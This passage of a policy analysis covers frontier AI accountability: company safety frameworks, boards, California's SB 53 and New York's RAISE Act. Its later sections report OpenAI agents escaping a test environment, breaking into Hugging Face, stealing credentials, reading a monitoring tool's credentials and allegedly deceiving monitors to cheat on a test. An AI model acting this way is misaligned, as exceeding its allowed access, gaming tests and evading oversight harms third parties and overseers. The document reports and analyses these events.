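OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world regardless of what OpenAI did, so strict safeguards on its own model would achieve less. Under the conditions it set itself, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

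Google's framework contains a similar idea with fewer conditions. When staff assess a model that could be misused, they may judge the added risk "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. They can also accept weaker security for model weights if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google doesn't have to announce that it has relied on either argument, or remain more careful than its rivals. It justifies these comparisons by saying that some protections help society only if the whole industry adopts them.

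These clauses make sense for a single release, because withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if a similar one is already on sale. But when every developer has such a clause, each can cite another's lapse, and standards may fall to the level of the least careful company. Anthropic warned of much the same outcome if careful developers stopped building. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this decline, although OpenAI would itself judge whether it had kept the promise.

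### How often the rules change

Anthropic published five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, compared with three revisions in the preceding two and a half years. Frequent changes can be reasonable, because the science is young and a rule from 2023 may be useless by 2026. Google's April update, for instance, introduced a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. But Anthropic's August report lists revised thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons, and readers trying to judge whether the company is getting closer to danger have to check whether the thresholds themselves have changed.

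A company can also change its own rules at a time that looks convenient. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. If the standard had been set by law, Anthropic would have had to ask someone outside the company for this exemption.

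OpenAI's two frameworks show that a legal duty can stop a company from leaving out a risk simply because it prefers to handle it elsewhere. In 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. It then addressed harmful manipulation in its 2026 governance framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy a European code that covers the subject. The new section is thin, as OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels of danger.

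Anthropic also replaced some firm requirements with a public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company ran the comparison, declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap. The company chose the goal, the test and the pass mark itself, though the result may well be a real achievement.

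### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three companies released important models without a system card:

- OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its system card more than three weeks later.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card, its name for a similar document, in mid-April.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model.
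- xAI released Grok 4 in July and did not publish a model card until August.

Google explained that the March release was "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. No one had the authority to settle the matter. Words such as "experimental" and "frontier" determine when a system card is due, and each company defined them for itself. California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

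A delay of a few weeks withholds information when it would be most useful. A researcher who learns in April that a model's testing was limited can't do much for the people who have been using it since March.

### OpenAI's review stages and safety cases

System cards also arrive too late to cover what happens inside a company before release, when a model may already be able to do damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model trains in an isolated environment without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. External deployment is release to customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

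OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee supervises, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "May" is too weak, because the group is the only one in the chain made up of safety specialists. The stages still improve on a framework that concentrates on the release decision, since a model with access to its developer's source code could cause serious harm even if it is never released.

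OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Outsiders can check little of this account, but it gives them specific times and causes to ask about.

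OpenAI also wants its staff to write safety cases before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases too, generally with a regulator to read them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them "an aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the framework for them. A safety case lays out its claims and evidence in order, which makes the argument easier to challenge. That helps only if readers want to look for flaws, and so far OpenAI's main readers are its own staff, although it has begun to let outside assessors work on site.

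Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An internal forum therefore controls some of the evidence available to every external forum.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, has considerable formal power. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed that the committee could halt a model's release even where the company's own thresholds allowed it. OpenAI did so to get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consent to its restructuring. The committee is not known to have halted a release under this agreement.

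An earlier OpenAI board used the most severe sanction a board has on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board controlled the non-profit at the top of the company, and no investor could outvote it. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

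Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had tried to hold him to account by removing him lost their own seats.

The board contributed to this by giving staff and investors almost no explanation, so they had little reason to accept its judgment. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the board had acted within its broad discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute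 over a dangerous model, but much stronger evidence that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the largest investor can move the company's work elsewhere.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given people without a financial stake power over its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. In 2025, for example, it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Trust also receives the company's risk reports, can demand an outside review of them and must approve the reviewers.

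When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's board seats, Fortune reported. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own, and they keep this control until the number of founders in the company has been below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

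This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to release models faster, but it also leaves public shareholders with almost no power to punish the company for releasing them too fast. The Trust is the only body with both the votes and the independence to punish the company, and nobody outside the company can make the Trust act or explain itself. Amodei is one of the founders who control the share and one of the two people who approve the risk reports.

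Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle replace enough directors to remove the company's CEO. Researchers could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did after its board fired Sam Altman in 2023. To prevail, the Trust would probably need to publish its reasons and have evidence that employees found convincing. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which might help.

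### Grades from outside

Outsiders can at least compare what the companies disclose. The best-known attempt is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The institute collects public documents, sends companies a questionnaire and asks independent experts to grade each company. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five companies did better than a D.

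The Future of Life Institute's latest index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. The reviewers also criticised several companies for seeking military work after banning it, and singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

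The index is useful for comparing companies because it assesses them all on the same questions. It has several weaknesses as a measure of safety. It depends heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a company that communicates well can score higher than one with better engineering that publishes less. A single grade also combines very different things, and someone who approves of defence contracts might rank the companies differently. The experts are independent, but the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in AI development. Companies that ignore the questionnaire risk only a bad grade.

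This assessment treats each company's own board as the forum and leaves aside what state and European law now add. Obligation, information and debate are at the developer's discretion, because the company writes its framework and can change it. Judgment is too, since executives normally decide whether a model is safe enough and boards review their decisions under the company's own rules. So is sanction, because OpenAI's staff and its largest investor reversed the one severe penalty a board has imposed. The exception is the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, which rests on commitments to two attorneys general and comes closest to the category "required by law but unused".

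## California's frontier AI disclosure law

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding one, SB 1047. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) states that SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and relies mainly on disclosure.

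### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

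Large developers must meet every duty in SB 53, while smaller ones must meet only a few. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a well-funded start-up could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's, fail to report a deadly incident and owe no fine under the law.

### What companies must disclose

| What | Who must provide it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
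| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summaries of the model's risk assessments | Large developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
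| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. But the company only has to describe its approach to each one. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company that never uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

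Companies can also change their frameworks as often as they like. Anthropic revised its framework five times in six months in 2026. The law allows this as long as the company publishes and justifies every material change. The justification can come up to 30 days after the change, and no official has to accept it.

The rule on release-day reports is stricter. A system card satisfies it, but the developer must publish the card by the time it releases the model. In 2025, Google explained releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card by saying the model was "experimental." That explanation would be harder to defend now, because SB 53 exempts a release to outsiders only if the release is mainly meant to develop or evaluate the model.

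The summaries about internal use cover the period before release, when the public sees nothing. They go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where companies file these summaries confidentially and where both companies and the public can report incidents.

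The office must review the incident reports that developers send and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not empower it to ask follow-up questions, order a company to change or delay a model, or reject a framework as too weak. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident may file an amended report but is not required to. The attorney general could presumably sue over a framework that left out one of the ten topics, but a framework that covered all ten with lax answers would comply.

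### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

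The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

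Three of the four kinds therefore require that someone was hurt or something was destroyed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to tell California. Only the deception clause covers near misses, and it applies when a model deceives its own developer, not when it attacks someone else. In 2026, the state considered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to be below the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

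This is a serious flaw in a law meant to warn the government early. An incident must be nearly disastrous before it has to be reported, so the office may receive very few reports until a disaster has happened.

### Holding companies to their own promises

The most important provision in SB 53 lets the attorney general take a large developer to court for breaking the framework it wrote for itself. The developer can also face a penalty for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. American regulators have long treated privacy policies in much the same way. A company has wide freedom over what it promises, but regulators can act against it if it breaks the promise.

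SB 53 can therefore punish a developer both for failing to give an account and for some of its conduct, which is more than Lindberg's definition of accountability requires. But the law judges that conduct by a standard the developer chose. If the developer's framework allows something reckless, the developer can do it openly without violating the framework.

The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a precise promise can now lead to a financial penalty, whereas before 2026 a developer risked only embarrassment. "We will not release a model that scores above 40% on this test" is easy to enforce, but "we will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate" is nearly impossible to enforce, so a careful lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording.

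A violation won't cost a developer very much. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law does not specify how to count them. For example, it doesn't say whether releasing a model without the safeguards promised in the developer's framework is one violation or a new one each day.

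### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the new law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

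OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, or working on its own for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex was not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

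The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it wrote the rule, found it unclear, and explained it in a document released with the model that the stricter reading would have held back. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should do the same with a safety framework. If a company can resolve ambiguities in its own framework on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow that framework will constrain it very little.

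The episode is also the best evidence so far that disclosure can work. Outsiders compared two public documents and found a possible breach within days of the release. They could have made the same comparison before SB 53, but they could not have cited a law or asked the attorney general to enforce it.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons for that policy, but it means the public cannot tell whether the office is investigating. No court is known to have ruled on the allegation or fined any developer under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little: companies choose a safety plan, may change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

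### What the public has learned in the first year

Developers have published frameworks and system cards under the law, and OpenAI wrote an entire second framework partly because of it. Much less is known about the incident reports and internal-use summaries, which are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, nobody outside the state government and the companies can say how many incident reports the office has received, if any. The office will anonymise and combine the information in its annual reports, so readers still won't learn which company reported what.

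Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as these concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction is sensible in principle, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. But each company decides what counts as a trade secret, and SB 53 does not expressly let any official read the unredacted version to check. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

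SB 53 also leaves out much of what researchers would like to know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the leading frontier developers were in the middle. The researchers collected these scores before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law's effects. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. SB 53 requires them to publish very little about any of these, so a developer could comply fully and still score poorly.

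### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, legislators rewrote it to match California's law, with the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. One small difference is that the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law omits those two words.

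The larger differences are in what happens after the documents arrive:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The clock starts once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which exists to run this law. Large developers pay for it.
- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule needs the office's agreement.
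- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement.

The filing requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about safety. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. A company that didn't file for a full year would owe $365,000, though the attorney general could also sue.

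The office's power to write regulations matters more. The office can add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could give itself something like the right to ask questions, which California's office lacks. The act already requires each large developer to name a contact to receive the office's inquiries, but it doesn't require anyone to answer them.

Whether New York uses these powers will depend partly on staff. The oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and the oversight office opened registration (EconoTimes,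 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Is disclosure the right place to start?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory disclosure should come first, because AI is developing too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. OpenAI has already declared its 2023 framework obsolete, which supports his argument. If California had written that framework's thresholds into a statute, legislators would now be trying to amend it while the models kept changing.

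Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, add that regulators face a dilemma over evidence. Acting too early can entrench bad rules, and waiting can leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out, because it trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and lets the government check it. They also think that early decisions about how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.)

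SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this, as does the Codex complaint, which came from a small watchdog group rather than a state inspector. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the regime "foundational but limited".

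Disclosure leads to accountability only if someone who can act on a document reads it. If a company reported that its safeguards had failed half of their tests, but its framework still allowed the release, California would have no ground under SB 53 to object. Bailey's argument is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to deny officials the right to ask questions, because that right would not go out of date however fast the technology changed.

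Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want better outside evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. Newsom, who once said the law "does a little, not enough", ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up stronger measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

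The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's life and widen incident reporting. It could also order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures would fill most of the gaps in SB 53, but they are only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds majority as urgent measures or take another faster route.

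### The threat from Washington

A federal law could override all of SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. To avoid duplication, the state can also let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Breaking the federal rule then counts as a violation of SB 53.

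So far, the federal government has opposed state AI laws without replacing them. Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Moses writes that a Justice Department litigation task force is targeting California's laws, among others. But SB 53 remains in force. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

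Other states are copying California's model despite the pressure. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as well as California and New York, and sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. This makes SB 53 a likely template for a national law. That worries Americans for Responsible Innovation, because if Congress adopted California's duties and barred states from going further, a first step would become the most any state could require.

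With the state of California as the forum, SB 53 has put two elements of accountability, obligation and information, into practice, because large developers now publish the frameworks and release-day reports that the law requires. The statute does not provide for debate, although the attorney general could demand answers in a lawsuit. The law requires judgment and sanction, but neither has been used, and both cover only whether a company disclosed what it had to, told the truth and kept its own rules.

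## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Hundreds of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, took part over about two and a half days. They downloaded private code and obtained login credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

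OpenAI had signed voluntary pledges and was subject to SB 53, but neither required it to tell anyone outside the company about the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and California sued four months later.

### Who learned what, and when

The earliest dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events of July from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

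| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | How they found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team learned that models in testing were reaching the open internet. | The team noticed it at the time. |
| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI learned that agents were moving around the company's network. They let the test continue. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face learned that it had an intruder. | Its own software detected the attack. |
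| 16 July | The public learned that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked whether the breach affected it. | Hugging Face published a notice. |
| 19 July | OpenAI linked an attack on its own systems to its cybersecurity test. | Its staff investigated. |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. | It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, because the intruder had used them. |
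| 21 July | The public learned whose agents they were. | OpenAI announced it. |
| 26 August | The public learned about the warnings in May and June. | OpenAI published its technical report. |
| 16 November | The public learned of more than 80 alleged losses of control. | California filed its complaint. |

Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before the company responsible did. Its notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the attack.

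California and OpenAI give different accounts of how the attacks were discovered. The state emphasises that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report has a section headed "OpenAI detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI found the attack on its own network without help but needed Hugging Face to tell it about the rest.

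The missed warnings are more serious than the slow discovery. About six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team knew that models were getting out. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) says more bluntly, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

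Outsiders waited five weeks after the announcement for most of OpenAI's side of the story. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026). The company eventually gave a much fuller account, but nobody could make it do so sooner.

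### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

Pho reported that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. Two require a death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A third would cover an unsupervised cyberattack like this one only if the harm reached the law's catastrophic scale.

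The remaining kind, deception of the developer, is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised, and they read the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The law exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. Still, acting without permission is not necessarily deception, and the law also requires the deception to show "materially increased" risk, a phrase vague enough to support either answer.

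The attorney general now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove that, the state will find it harder to maintain that nothing reportable happened.

The lack of a reporting duty made little difference to the public once OpenAI knew about the attack. Even if SB 53 had applied, the company would have had 15 days from 20 July to file a report, and it went public after one day. The lack of a duty mattered much more in late May. If developers had been required to report escapes from a test environment within 15 days, California would have learned of the escape by mid-June, about a month before the intrusion. The Office of Emergency Services could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, but someone at OpenAI would have had to sign a report describing the escape and would probably have asked why the tests were still running.

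State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, says Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. He has a point on reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

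### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

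OpenAI has practical reasons to ask for the amendment. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the request may help OpenAI keep its lead, because large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it presumably wants its rivals to face the same. This self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so the amendment doesn't have to burden start-ups.

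The definition of a serious incident is a bigger problem. OpenAI proposed a definition that covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not include the escape in late May, when the models got around OpenAI's own controls, although the word "could" makes this debatable. It also would not cover agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

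OpenAI's amendment would therefore require developers to monitor for problems, but under it the best early warnings might not count as serious incidents. A better definition of a serious incident would include the escape itself, whether or not the model went on to attack anyone.

### The investigation and the complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate without SB 53. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks e-commerce news item relaying Politico's reporting, records that he had opened an investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta and another attorney general had already obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in return for approving its restructuring in 2025.

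His office sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

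The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, because a loss of control could be anything from one unauthorised web request to a break-in at a government database. The state says it asked for such a list and did not get it.

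Bonta filed the complaint on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company. Its caption cites two general laws, not SB 53.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This second allegation resembles a claim under SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its framework, but the Unfair Competition Law covers much more because it can apply to any misleading statement a company makes to customers or the public.

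The second claim is public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted water and blocked roads. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers. In the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office objected that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

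The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two because the court would have to decide how much danger a developer may impose on strangers, rather than judge OpenAI by its own promises. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer. But courts have little experience applying nuisance law to software, and nuisance cases can be slow. Santa Clara County, later joined by other California cities and counties, sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, and the case took until 2019 to end, with a $305 million settlement.

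### What the state wants from the court

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

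The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. But in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person deceived, under a false-advertising law with the same maximum per violation. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted the same way, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Judges can set a much lower amount per violation.

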